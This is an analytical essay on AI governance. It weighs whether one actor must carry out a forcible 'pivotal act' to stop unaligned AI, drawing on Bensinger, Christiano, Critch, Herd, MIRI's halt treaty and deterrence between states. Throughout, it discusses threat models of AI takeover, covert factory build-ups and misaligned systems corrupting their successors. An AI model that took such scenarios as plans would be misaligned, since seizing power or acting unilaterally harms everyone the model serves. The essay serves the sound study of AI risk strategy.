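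The person who cited the experiment took it as a good sign for the world's governments, if they could control the data centres. The result is less comforting when a single defeat is fatal, because a side with a 99 percent chance of winning each contest has a 63 percent chance of losing at least one in a hundred. Hex is also a poor model of the attacks that worry Bensinger, because both players see the whole board and neither can prepare a move in secret.

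The requirement that preparation be cheap or easy to hide comes from the example of nuclear weapons. They are strongly offense-dominant, because a country can do little against a nuclear launch except threaten to retaliate. Tyre points out that they also require scarce uranium and a complicated development process, which has helped the international community limit them to about nine powers. If anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with household materials, he sees very little hope that any agreement could have contained them. A ban on a strongly offense-dominant weapon can therefore still be possible, as long as preparing the weapon is expensive and hard to hide.

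Tyre does not find this very reassuring. Governments would have to predict which weapons the next generation of AI could invent, ban them in advance and hope that all of them were hard to build. He adds that a world able to do this could simply ban AGI, which he calls the master adversarial technology. That does not necessarily follow. An AGI ban might be easier to enforce because training the most advanced AI takes enormous data centres, but AGI is also extremely profitable, and governments that will not give up a source of wealth might still agree to ban a weapon that none of them wants anybody to use.

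Even if no form of conflict favours a sudden attack, Tyre expects a more intelligent system to remain dangerous. It could earn money on the stock market, sell better products or make faster progress in AI research, and let its gains compound over months or years. Once it had more resources as well as more intelligence, it could win something that looked like an ordinary war. This slower strategy requires the unaligned system to stay ahead, so it would not work if aligned AI were equally capable.

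### The attacker picks the route

Tyre thinks the conditions for a pivotal act will probably hold, mainly because of *adverse selection*, in which someone with a choice keeps choosing what is worst for the other party. This is a more general form of the weakest-link objection to Christiano. The attacker will choose the kind of attack that suits it best, so the balance of the whole conflict will depend on that kind, however many others favour the defender.

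An illustration with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are 20 independent routes to killing everyone, and each has a 5 percent chance of being impossible to defend. Somebody who examined them one at a time would be right to feel confident about each. The chance that all 20 can be defended is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36 percent. The chance that at least one cannot is

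1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent.

So a person can believe that defence will probably work against each attack anyone names, and also that some attack will probably get through. This explains some of the frustration on both sides. Optimists ask for one convincing example and show how people might defend against it, and pessimists answer that the next example might be different.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the routes are independent. If they are all open or all closed together, for instance because one general advance in detecting hidden laboratories would close all of them, the chance that at least one is open could be as low as 5 percent. Tyre's requirement about cost also lowers the chance. If only a quarter of the undefendable routes are cheap or quiet enough to escape a ban, each route has a 1.25 percent chance of being both undefendable and impossible to ban, and the chance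 that at least one of the 20 meets both conditions falls to about 22 percent.

A reader of Tyre's essay objected that by this reasoning Russia should obviously have been able to demolish Ukraine. Russia could choose from many avenues of attack, so adverse selection should have led it to one that Ukraine could not defend against, but this did not happen. The reader also thought that strongly offense-dominant weapons are rare, and that each one, with the possible exception of nuclear weapons, wins in only one area of war. German submarines had a stranglehold on Allied shipping in the Atlantic during the First World War, but Germany still lost the war.

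Tyre is unsure what to think about this and offers two possible answers. The first is that aggressors usually want to conquer their targets or take what they own, and total war is rare. If Russia had wanted to destroy the Ukrainian people and state completely, its nuclear weapons would have been enough. He guesses that AI systems might fight to the death more often, since their motive might be to eliminate future competitors rather than to seize anything. The second is that history gives a biased sample. When one side has an overwhelming advantage, the conflict does not happen or ends quickly, so people mainly remember conflicts in which attack and defence were nearly balanced.

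The answer about motives is stronger. A conqueror has to occupy a country and keep it useful, but an attacker that wants only to kill can ignore those difficulties. Adverse selection is therefore more plausible as a claim about extinction than about war in general. The answer about biased samples helps Tyre less. If the historical record leaves out one-sided cases, it may also leave out attacks that nobody attempted because the defence was too strong, and then history provides little evidence for either side. The submarine example still shows that an attack can fully achieve its immediate aim and not be enough. A hostile AI needs a way to kill everyone, or to leave the survivors unable to resist whatever it does next.

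### How fast the risk has to fall

Adverse selection might leave a route of attack open at first, but people could later close it. Tyre argues that they still would not be safe for long, because the balance of attack and defence depends on the technology of the time. Armoured knights dominated the battlefield until longbows and firearms made them vulnerable. Even if the first AI systems that can do science and engineering arrive when defence happens to be easier, the next generation may follow within months and open new fields of technology, "re-rolling the dice". He concludes that the conditions for a pivotal act will eventually hold.

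Tyre's own examples also show defenders catching up. Cannons dominated naval war until shipbuilders made ironclads, and submarines dominated merchant ships until navies organised convoys. In an ordinary war a country can survive the interval between a new weapon and its countermeasure, but if the weapon kills everybody, nobody is left to develop a countermeasure. Tyre also considers that superintelligent systems might work out a long sequence of weapons and countermeasures in advance and build only the ones still useful at the end. New technology would then bring fewer surprises. He thinks the question needs much more study.

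Whether "sooner or later" amounts to a serious danger depends on how the risk changes over time. Take six actors, matching Yudkowsky's leader and the five that catch up with it, and suppose that each has a 2 percent chance per year of releasing an AI that kills everyone. These numbers are invented as well. Together the six create a risk of about 12 percent a year, and if that rate never changes, the chance of disaster within ten years is

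1 − exp(−10 × 0.12) = 1 − exp(−1.2) ≈ 70 percent.

Now suppose that better defences and agreements halve the rate every year. It is 12 percent in the first year, 6 percent in the second, 3 percent in the third, and so on. The running total of these rates gets ever closer to 24 percent without exceeding it, so the total risk levels off at

1 − exp(−0.24) ≈ 21 percent.

That is a terrible risk, but the world in this example has a 79 percent chance of surviving forever without a pivotal act. Whether to act would depend on how dangerous the act was. At the end of the first year, the remaining risk is about 11 percent, so a pivotal act with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would make things worse. In the example with a constant rate, nine more years would bring a risk of about 66 percent, so the same act could be worth attempting.

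If the risk falls too slowly, disaster is still certain eventually. For example, if the yearly rate were 12 percent divided by the number of the year (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total would grow without limit, though the probability of disaster would reach only about 46 percent after a century. The spread of AGI can also cancel out progress in making each actor safer. If each actor becomes half as dangerous every year while the number of actors doubles, the overall rate stays at 12 percent and the ten-year risk is again 70 percent.

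Bensinger's argument therefore works only if the risk falls too slowly, and a current advantage for attackers does not show that it will. The risk would fall too slowly if each of Tyre's repeated dice rolls were about as dangerous as the last. But the same generations of AI that invent weapons also give defenders better sensors, medicines and factories. If these improvements accumulate, later rolls may be much safer than early ones. Neither writer has measured how the danger changes from one generation to the next.

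Christiano also objects to counting in years. He thinks it makes more sense to measure how much thinking and acting gets done, which he calls subjective time. By this measure, if AI systems do a century's worth of work on treaties and defences in one year, society has had a century to prepare. Christiano found it strange that Bensinger spoke of five years after AGI, since he would guess that five calendar years after transformative AI are effectively many subjective millennia. He is therefore content to leave the harder dangers to a later society.

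Measuring time subjectively doesn't reduce the later danger, though it makes the danger seem more distant. If attackers think as fast as defenders, inventions and countermeasures both arrive sooner, and a risk of 1 percent per subjective decade becomes a large risk in one calendar year. Christiano's argument works only if defenders gain more from each century of thought than attackers do. He has some reason to expect this while the aligned side is much larger, but that reason is weakest for the attacks Tyre's conditions focus on, which need few resources and are hidden.

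### Aligned AI with many owners

Bensinger's worry arises even if no misaligned systems exist. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) explains in more detail how a world of obedient AGIs could end in disaster. In his scenario, takeoff is fairly slow, nobody carries out a pivotal act, and AGI spreads to more and more owners. Eventually these systems become capable of *recursive self-improvement*, meaning they can repeatedly make themselves more intelligent without human help.

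One owner then orders an AGI to hide and build factories that can build more factories. The AGI uses them to improve itself and develop new weapons, until it has a weapon that will win with no more bloodshed than its owner will accept. Herd thinks secure computer networks, which many people hope aligned AI will provide, would not stop an AGI that works outside them. Its factories could be underground, or far from Earth if necessary.

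Herd compares the situation to a *prisoner's dilemma* with many players and only one round. Each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody did. In a game with many rounds, players have a reason to cooperate because others can punish a betrayal later. Herd fears that the first owner to attack, probably a vicious one, would win outright and leave nobody able to retaliate.

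Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, notes that a large body of past literature has linked an advantage in attack to worse outcomes. Wars become more likely because attacks are more likely to succeed, and states have more reason to strike pre-emptively. In Herd's world, even an owner who wants nothing from the others may attack for fear of what they are building. The comparison with AI was not well developed in 2024. A commenter on Herd's post called the offense-defense balance "a giant crux", was astonished not to know of any literature on it, and had only an old forum post and a Twitter poll with 30 votes to go by.

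Another commenter pointed out a tension between two of Herd's claims, that a pivotal act would be difficult in a slow takeoff and that the first to attack probably wins. An attack that defeats every rival and prevents new ones from arising differs from a pivotal act only in its purpose. If the attack is feasible, a decent group could do the same thing first, and if it isn't, the vicious owner cannot stay dominant either. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be bloody and dangerous. Decent people might postpone it until it would do even more harm, and the worst actor might be the one who finally did it. This makes the scenario consistent, but the problem is then what people are willing to order rather than what AI can do.

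The most important objection in the comments is that rapid growth helps both sides. Attackers can build factories that build factories, but so can the much larger group that wants to stop them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hidden owner starts with a thousandth of everyone else's combined resources. If both sides double their resources every month, the ratio is the same after ten years. If the owner doubles every month and the others double only once a year, the owner catches up in about eleven months.

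Herd expects something like the second case, because good people would be reluctant to turn the Earth or the Moon over to military production and upset the world's power structure. He also thinks the attacker has a physical advantage, since it is easier to release a lot of energy in one place than to build something that can withstand it. He acknowledges that the real dynamics are more complex and that nobody knows the answer. The scenario depends on the difference between the two growth rates, and a society that suspected such a build-up would have a strong reason to grow faster.

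The build-up might also be hard to hide. One commenter pointed out that early AGI would probably improve itself as human developers do, by doing research and planning new training runs, rather than by directly editing its own mind. It would need either a large cluster of commercial GPUs or extremely precise manufacturing, and both are hard to obtain in secret. Herd agreed that this would delay the danger until robots with roughly human abilities were on the market, which he expected within ten years, but he worried that the delay would make people complacent. On Tyre's analysis, the delay could be the period when a ban is possible, because preparation would still be expensive and conspicuous.

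Another reply is that every owner would have superhuman advice. Each owner's AGI would presumably recommend cooperation if a winner-take-all contest was likely to end in disaster and cooperation would leave most participants better off. Herd hopes this is true but doubts that cooperation is the better choice for a selfish owner. An aggressor who expected to survive and then rebuild society to suit himself might attack despite excellent advice.

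### Deterrence when defence fails

People have lived for decades with nuclear weapons that they cannot reliably block, because a country that attacks expects retaliation. So even if premise 2 is true, attackers might still hold back. One commenter told Herd that having more AGI owners could even make the world safer. Everyone except the aggressor wants to survive, so more owners would mean a larger coalition against an attack and more people watching for hidden preparations. Herd agreed that deterrence might be worth reviving but thought the comparison with nuclear weapons was imperfect, because the owner of an advanced AGI might expect to escape the terrible damage that a nuclear power can expect if it strikes first. The owner would also no longer need other people's cooperation once its factories could supply everything.

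Participants in the other discussion of pivotal acts debated the same issue by imagining one aligned and one unaligned superintelligence. One argued that extra intelligence cannot produce a wall that withstands the strongest wall-breaking weapon. Another replied that the aligned AI needs no wall. It could make so many copies of itself, each committed to unrestrained retaliation, that the unaligned AI could not be confident of destroying them all. The first participant answered that such threats work on governments because governments care about their cities and citizens, whereas an AI that cares about nothing on Earth and can launch backup copies into space has much less to lose.

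The defender of deterrence gave an example in which an AI that starts a war has a 70 percent chance of losing nothing and a 30 percent chance of losing 99 percent of everything it values, while peace would certainly secure 60 percent. An AI that maximises expected value would choose war, which is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 1 = 70.3 percent on average, although the defender concluded that it would choose peace. With these odds, deterrence would work only if peace offered more than 70.3 percent. Deterrence therefore depends both on uncertainty about who would win and on how well the two sides could share the world. An AI that was sure of victory would have no reason to share.

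Herd eventually concluded that people could survive with a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments, but not indefinitely without a better way to coordinate. If the systems had many owners, he thought survival would require universal surveillance or an end to the spread of AGI. He hopes the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium and promise to share the benefits. They would then use their own AGI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. Tyre also leaves open who should act, and says "something like a pivotal act" could come from a single project, a state or a coalition of states.

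## The case against a pivotal act even if equal capability falls short

Someone could accept almost all of Bensinger's argument and still not want an AI laboratory to act. If every other actor must be stopped from building or releasing an AI that would kill everyone, an alliance of states could do this by enforcing a treaty. Christiano and Critch both prefer something like this. Christiano thinks the danger that remains under parity is mostly a problem for later governments. Critch thinks humanity needs to change course sooner, but objects to one organisation planning to impose that change by force.

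### Christiano's order of responses

Christiano told Bensinger how he expects societies to respond to technologies that could destroy the world, in rough order. They build defensive technology, most urgently against bioterrorism. States also pass laws and sign treaties that limit access to the dangerous technology. Where no narrow agreement can work, they try for stronger general agreements and perhaps a strong world government.

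With engineered disease, for example, better air filters and faster vaccines would make an outbreak less deadly whoever caused it. Laws could require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers. If people could one day make the same DNA at home, states might need something far more intrusive, such as the preventive policing that Nick Bostrom discusses in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis."

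This order is attractive because a society gives up only as much freedom as the danger has so far required. However, the society might take the next step too late. Christiano expects laws and treaties to hold for subjective decades or centuries, but a subjective century might last only one calendar year. Governments would then have to negotiate the next treaties in months, which they could do only if they had handed much of the work to AI.

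Christiano (2016) had already accepted, in *Handling destructive technology*, that solving AI control puts off the hardest problem. He wrote that it is "delaying the inevitable" as far as global coordination is concerned, but still very valuable. He was answering the argument that people don't need to solve AI control in advance if they learn to coordinate before advanced AI arrives, and that if they never learn to, some other technology will destroy them anyway.

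The dilemma leaves out the case in which people fail to coordinate before advanced AI but manage it afterwards. Let *p* be the chance that they succeed beforehand, and *q* the chance that, having failed, they succeed later but before a catastrophe. If AI control is what keeps them alive in between, solving it saves the world with a probability of

(1 − *p*) × *q*.

In a later exchange, Christiano said that his argument depended on *q* being at least one half. His critic thought one half was far too high, because the 2016 post had argued only that AI could help coordination as much as it helps destructive technology. If *p* is 20 percent, solving control adds 40 percentage points to the chance of survival when *q* is one half, and 8 points when *q* is 10 percent. Much of the disagreement with Bensinger is also about *q*, which he thinks is very low unless somebody carries out a pivotal act.

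Christiano complains that nobody has argued why a world government would come from a laboratory rather than from states, and he is partly right. Yudkowsky does give reasons to expect governments to fail. He thinks they would have between three months and two years to act, and he doesn't see them discussing anything on the necessary scale. But these reasons don't show that a company, which has no army or legal authority, would do better.

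A reader of Critch described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Somebody who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need nobody's consent, and somebody who already ruled the world would need no special technology. Realistic plans require some of both, and a group with less of one needs more of the other. At parity, the laboratory cannot count on technology to make consent unnecessary, because its system is only as capable as the strongest unaligned one and perhaps no more capable than those of several other careful developers.

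### The harm done by planning

Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, criticizes an argument that he says he had heard from dozens of people. Its premises are that AGI could kill everyone unless its developers align it extremely carefully, and that if the first group with safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. Its conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

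Critch accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, though he would say that "the world" lets the other projects continue. He argues that a company close to AGI will probably develop other surprising abilities first. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation, so the company doesn't have to do all the work or make every judgement itself.

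He also thinks that the plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out. A company that intends to shut down its rivals by force has to hire people who will tolerate hostility toward the rest of the world, and other institutions stop trusting it. As it grows, recruits who doubt the plan make their colleagues suspicious, and people who have waited years for a powerful tool feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. When employees leave and spread news of the plan, rivals fear for their physical safety as well as their business and take more risks to get to AGI first.

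In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the company's own chief executive should be nervous about developers who would break into other people's property for the greater good, because they might one day walk out with the company's AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

Critch wants humanity to be able to destroy hardware in emergencies, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible state is developing one unsafely, because destroying chips does less damage than bombing cities. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build this capability.

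One defender of pivotal acts replied that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they were even comparable to the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. Defenders called the political route obviously impossible. As a test of what governments can do, they proposed a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous. Critch answered that his critic was still judging the act without considering what leads up to it. He argued that a laboratory has to spend years becoming an organisation that could destroy every rival's hardware, and that others will notice.

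Whether a government can ban gain-of-function research is useful but inconclusive evidence of whether it could restrain AI. Few powerful interests would lose much from such a ban, so a government that can't manage one will probably struggle to restrain its most valuable industry. But AI may be easier to restrict in some ways, because the most advanced systems still need huge numbers of specialised chips, while a few scientists can alter a virus in an ordinary laboratory. A state may also see another state's superintelligence as a direct threat to its own power, whereas it seldom sees foreign virology research that way.

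Someone else argued that a laboratory's attitude toward pivotal acts hardly matters, because once it has an aligned AGI, it will ask the AGI what to do, and the AGI will talk it out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. Rivals can foresee this, so the laboratory's earlier plans should not make them race harder. But a rival that suspects the AGI is misaligned, or aligned only with its owners, would be just as frightened.

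Critch's claims about trust and racing are predictions, and he had no example to test them on. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured a forcible act, but wrote that no successful laboratory favoured one.

### A change of course with many authors

Critch's alternative is a *pivotal process*, in which many institutions each bring about part of a change that makes the world safe. His example of the result is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters, others built them and each state installed them on its own territory.

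He asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that such a system would be enough, because he is writing about how people could reach that result. He thinks a process is safer because it does not change the whole world at once, and easier because nobody has to fear a secret plan and the laboratories don't have to recruit people who think like villains. He does not predict that humanity will solve the coordination problems involved.

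Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he talks about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that a vague proposal can easily sound gentler than it is. He is right that spreading the work among many institutions does not remove the coercion. If the network covers only the states that agreed to it, a reckless project can move elsewhere.

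The example also has technical problems. A commenter with a career in hardware and software systems thought that a non-nuclear pulse emitter would in practice be something like a missile, and asked what would happen if the emitter was in the United States and the suspected AI in China or Russia. Another commenter argued that an imprecise automatic detector would either shut down harmless machines or let rogue AI through. Keeping a detector precise would require constant updates to recognise new kinds of AI, and an attacker could then target the people who write the updates. Without updates, the detector would work only if its designers had solved an extremely hard problem in advance.

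Even a very accurate detector would make many mistakes on this scale. If it watched a billion machines and wrongly flagged one in a million each year, it would trigger the destruction of a thousand machines a year by mistake, some of them perhaps in hospitals or in other countries' armed forces. The commenter who compared the emitters to missiles suggested that people review every alarm before the system acts on it. That would prevent some mistakes, but it would slow the response to an AI that can copy itself in minutes.

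Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but did not want people to consider only processes. He worried that weak points would be harder to see in proposals with many steps and actors, and that committees would delay projects until it was too late. He also noted that "safer" can mean either doing less harm oneself or leaving the world in less danger. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that refuses to attempt a pivotal act may do less harm itself and still leave the world in greater danger.

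Bensinger worries about delay largely because he expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones. Equal capability would reduce that disadvantage. A careful laboratory with a system as capable as any other would have more time to consult governments than the laboratory he had in mind, though perhaps still not enough.

He also argued that people who think a pivotal act is probably unnecessary should not make the subject shameful to discuss, because they may be wrong. Suppose the chance that an act is necessary is *n*. Suppose too that the stigma lowers the chance of survival by *a* if an act is necessary, and raises it by *b*, through greater trust and less racing, if it isn't. The stigma is worth having only if

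(1 − *n*) × *b* > *n* × *a*.

At *n* = 10 percent, a figure Bensinger used as an example, *b* has to be more than a ninth of *a* for the stigma to be wise. If the stigma takes away 18 percentage points where an act is necessary, it must add more than 2 points elsewhere, which Critch could reasonably believe. At *n* = 90 percent, *b* would have to be more than nine times *a*. Bensinger thought that a large majority of humanity's hope lay in a pivotal act, and he put the chance that processes would save the future at 2 to 5 percent. He and Critch could therefore disagree about whether the stigma was wise even if they agreed about all its effects.

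### What counts as a pivotal act

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a pivotal act. In the forum discussion that cited the Hex experiment, one participant described his usual plan for ending the acute risk period, in which researchers find a way to align AI at low cost, nearly everyone adopts it, and regulation deals with the few who do not. He expected Yudkowsky to call this a pivotal act that relies on an alignment method nobody will find in time. But he had noticed that people who tried to reason like Yudkowsky often rejected the plan because it contained no sudden, dramatic step. They believed that everyone dies without a pivotal act, did not recognise the plan as one, and concluded that everyone would die.

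If "pivotal act" means anything that ends the acute risk period, it includes an enforced treaty and, if they worked, Christiano's gradual measures. The claim that humanity needs a pivotal act would then mean little more than that humanity has to become safe somehow. If the term means one actor's sudden use of overwhelming technology, the claim is highly controversial, and evidence for the broader claim does not support it.

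The definition on Arbital is somewhere in between. It excludes anything that merely adds to a "large pool of goodness", a phrase quoted in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. An AI that proves theorems would be excluded, because it would help alignment research by advancing mathematics, but many other things also help that research. An AI that copied human researchers into computers could be pivotal, because the copies would not otherwise exist and could do decades or centuries of unhurried research. By this standard, a treaty that stopped dangerous AI development would qualify, but another safety conference would not.

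A treaty that only bought time would also need a plan for using that time. One commenter explained that a delay of a few years can be pivotal with such a plan. For example, a six-year delay is enough if people have a second plan that succeeds as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI. Otherwise, the delay has to last as long as the remaining work takes.

Another commenter wanted to drop the term "pivotal act" because he thought it encouraged people to look for heroic deeds. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of protection, each of which stops some failures from spreading. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but nobody designs power stations around that possibility. A defender answered that AGI is a new kind of event and that we can learn little about it from general rules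 about complex systems. The comparison also depends on engineers being able to learn from small failures, and Bensinger and Yudkowsky doubt they could do so with a system able to kill everyone.

Even if people agreed on what "pivotal act" means, some disagreements would remain. The world might end up with equally few dangerous projects if a laboratory melted every GPU overnight or if a hundred states agreed over ten years to give up most of their GPUs. The two cases would differ in who decided, whether the people affected consented, how much time anyone had to notice a mistake, and who held power afterwards.

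### A halt ordered by governments

MIRI's public position has since moved towards state action. *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to the danger of superintelligence, calls for governments to halt development. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless there is an aggressive policy response soon, which they think would let people avert the catastrophe.

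The case for a halt begins with the difficulty of alignment. Developers cannot reliably give the AI systems they train particular goals or check which goals those systems have. Many alignment problems appear only once a system is too powerful for its developers to survive a mistake. MIRI thinks better methods are possible in principle but considers them a distant hope.

Later in 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, verify how people use them and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. The team admitted that the political will for the treaty did not yet exist.

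The halt has largely replaced the pivotal act as a practical recommendation. Both would stop other people from building a lethal AI, but states would carry out the halt openly and before anybody has AGI, so it does not depend on aligning a powerful system first. The halt is itself a pivotal act in the broad sense of the term, provided it lasts until people know how to build superintelligence safely. It would also require much of what Yudkowsky called unachievable in 2022, when he wrote that the world could not simply decide not to build AGI.

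If aligned AI is as capable as the strongest unaligned AI, MIRI's main reason for a halt no longer applies, because careful developers would know how to align the most capable systems. The remaining reason is the one Bensinger gave Christiano. If attackers have a large enough advantage, even a world full of alignable AI needs to limit who may build it, and a halt could give states time to set those limits.

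A halt of this kind is at least designed to bind the least careful actor, because it applies to everyone with enough chips, whatever their intentions. But as the cost of training falls, a fixed limit on computing power could miss some dangerous projects within a few years. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware, though research is much harder to monitor. States outside the coalition would also have to join or face pressure, so the halt would still involve some of the coercion that Yudkowsky asked Critch about.

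### Deterrence between states

A different proposal relies on threats between states. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, and presented it in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*. They argue that governments see advanced AI as a route to military dominance and that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change this.

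The paper's central idea is *mutual assured AI malfunction*. If one state tries to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. Each state holds back because it knows this. The paper combines this threat with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen each country's economy and defences.

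A single laboratory or state that planned a pivotal act would be an obvious target. Whatever its purpose, an American project to shut down every other AI project would look to Beijing like the bid for dominance that the threat is meant to prevent. Rivals who learn of such a plan may attack as well as race, which extends Critch's argument about fear to military action.

An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack it knows has happened, but to prevent superintelligence it has to strike beforehand, based on a guess about how close its rival is. If it waits for clear evidence, it may be too late, and if it acts on a false alarm, it may start a war. The threat of a strike also gives states a reason to hide or bury their data centres, which makes these guesses less accurate. Even successful sabotage only delays superintelligence,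 and states would still have to work out how to use the extra time.

Deterrence also works best on states, which have cities to lose and large projects that spies can find. On a Lawfare podcast, Hendrycks said that AI able to create biological weapons would be very dangerous in the hands of rogue actors but less interesting to a superpower. He expected the superpowers to cooperate in keeping this ability from spreading, for the same reason that they have the Biological Weapons Convention. The critic of Christiano also thought that states had little interest in such weapons, but feared that they would therefore never build defences against a plague.

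Both may be right, since governments can agree to ban a weapon without preparing for its use. But the convention is not an encouraging model for enforcement. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. If one hidden laboratory could kill everyone, an agreement would fail unless every party obeyed it.

### Promises and talks in 2026

Several of these ideas entered ordinary politics in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

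Evaluators could catch a careless decision only at a company that lets them in, and slowing down only the companies that agree would let the others catch up. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, a few days after his company, Meta, had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The accord covers more companies than Amodei's commitment did, but signatories can legally abandon it, and it doesn't apply to developers in other countries or to anyone who trains a dangerous system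 from published work.

MIRI's draft treaty would first need the consent of the United States and China. Axios reported that after a summit in September the two countries agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. As of early October 2026, the agreement did not limit what either side could build. The channel could let one government warn the other that an AI has escaped and is spreading, which might prevent a war over a misunderstanding. But it could not stop a careless laboratory from releasing the AI, and if attackers have the advantage that Bensinger fears, a warning sent after the release comes too late.

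## Whether equal capability would last

Bensinger granted equal capability at only one point in time, five years after the invention of AGI. A commenter in the 2022 thread suggested that the real point of disagreement was Yudkowsky's belief that a hard takeoff is possible. If one system can quickly gain enormous power over the rest of the world, earlier equality would not protect anyone once it had done so.

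Bensinger's argument assumes that attackers have an advantage over equally capable defenders. The commenter reaches the same conclusion without that assumption, because after a hard takeoff the defenders are no longer equally capable. Someone who thinks defence is easy between equals would therefore still have to answer the commenter's objection.

### Equal at one moment or throughout the growth

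As the commenter reconstructs it, Yudkowsky's reasoning is that a hard takeoff is likely, so somebody must carry out a pivotal act before an unaligned system takes off. A safe AI design therefore matters only if the AI can do something concrete that makes the act possible, which is why Yudkowsky keeps asking researchers what they want their system to do. Whether aligned AI can compete with unaligned AI is not a factor in this reasoning.

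The commenter allowed one solution, which is to build systems whose alignment is robust to a hard takeoff. But if an aligned system takes off first and stays aligned, its owners suddenly become more powerful than everybody else and have to decide whether to let other people's systems take off too. Stopping those systems would be a pivotal act. Robust alignment would make that act safer to attempt, but would make it unnecessary only if many aligned systems grew together and no unaligned one got far ahead of them.

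So "competitive" has to mean more than it did in Bensinger's concession. To stay competitive throughout a takeoff, an aligned system must also start growing about as early as an unaligned one, grow about as fast, and still be aligned at the end.

Suppose two identical systems can redesign themselves, and each redesign takes a week and doubles the system's capability. The careless owner starts the next redesign at once, while the careful owner first spends a week checking that the new version still does what people want. After ten weeks, the careless owner has finished ten redesigns and the careful owner five. The careless owner's system is now 1,024 times as capable as it was at the start, and the careful owner's is 32 times as capable, so the careless owner is ahead by a factor of 32. The alignment tax of one week per redesign halved the careful owner's rate of growth.

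The careful owner could skip the checks to keep up. If each redesign then had a 99 percent chance of leaving the system aligned, the system would have about a 60 percent chance of still being aligned after 50 redesigns.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe how this trade-off could arise in practice. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They warn that as people do less of the AI research, they may lose the opportunity and expertise to find faults, and that a misaligned system could corrupt the development of its successors. They also consider reliable oversight of AI by AI an unsolved problem.

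Christiano mainly answers that such a jump is unlikely, because AI will get better at research gradually. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* made the related point that if AI systems about as good as people at software engineering, security and AI research exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the superhuman systems will arrive in a very different world. Someone replying agreed that this was a bad point to exaggerate, because it is where the essay's supporters disagree with their closest allies. So it matters a great deal how close developers are in capability today, and whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

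### How far apart developers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best models. Anybody can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Epoch also estimates that the median time a model holds the lead is about seven weeks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimates that the leading Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

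These gaps are short, but what a gap means depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every *d* months, a developer that is *L* months behind faces a leader that is

2^(*L*/*d*)

times as capable. The same lag can therefore be a nuisance or a rout:

| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
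| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 11 times | 128 times |

"Capability" here could mean the length of the tasks a system can complete. If the leader is ahead by a factor of two, its AI can do jobs that take a person four hours when the follower's can do jobs that take two. If the factor is sixteen, the leader's AI can do jobs of 32 hours, nearly a working week. A sixteenfold lead in task length doesn't make the leader sixteen times as powerful in a conflict. As Tyre's example of the drone fleets showed, nobody knows how many extra machines would make up for a given lead in intelligence.

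Each leading model has held the top position only briefly, which suggests that none has yet pulled far ahead of the others, though the model that takes the lead can come from the same company. Public comparisons may also miss an important gap. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first, so a company could automate much of its research before outsiders noticed. Its rivals would then be further behind than the released models indicate.

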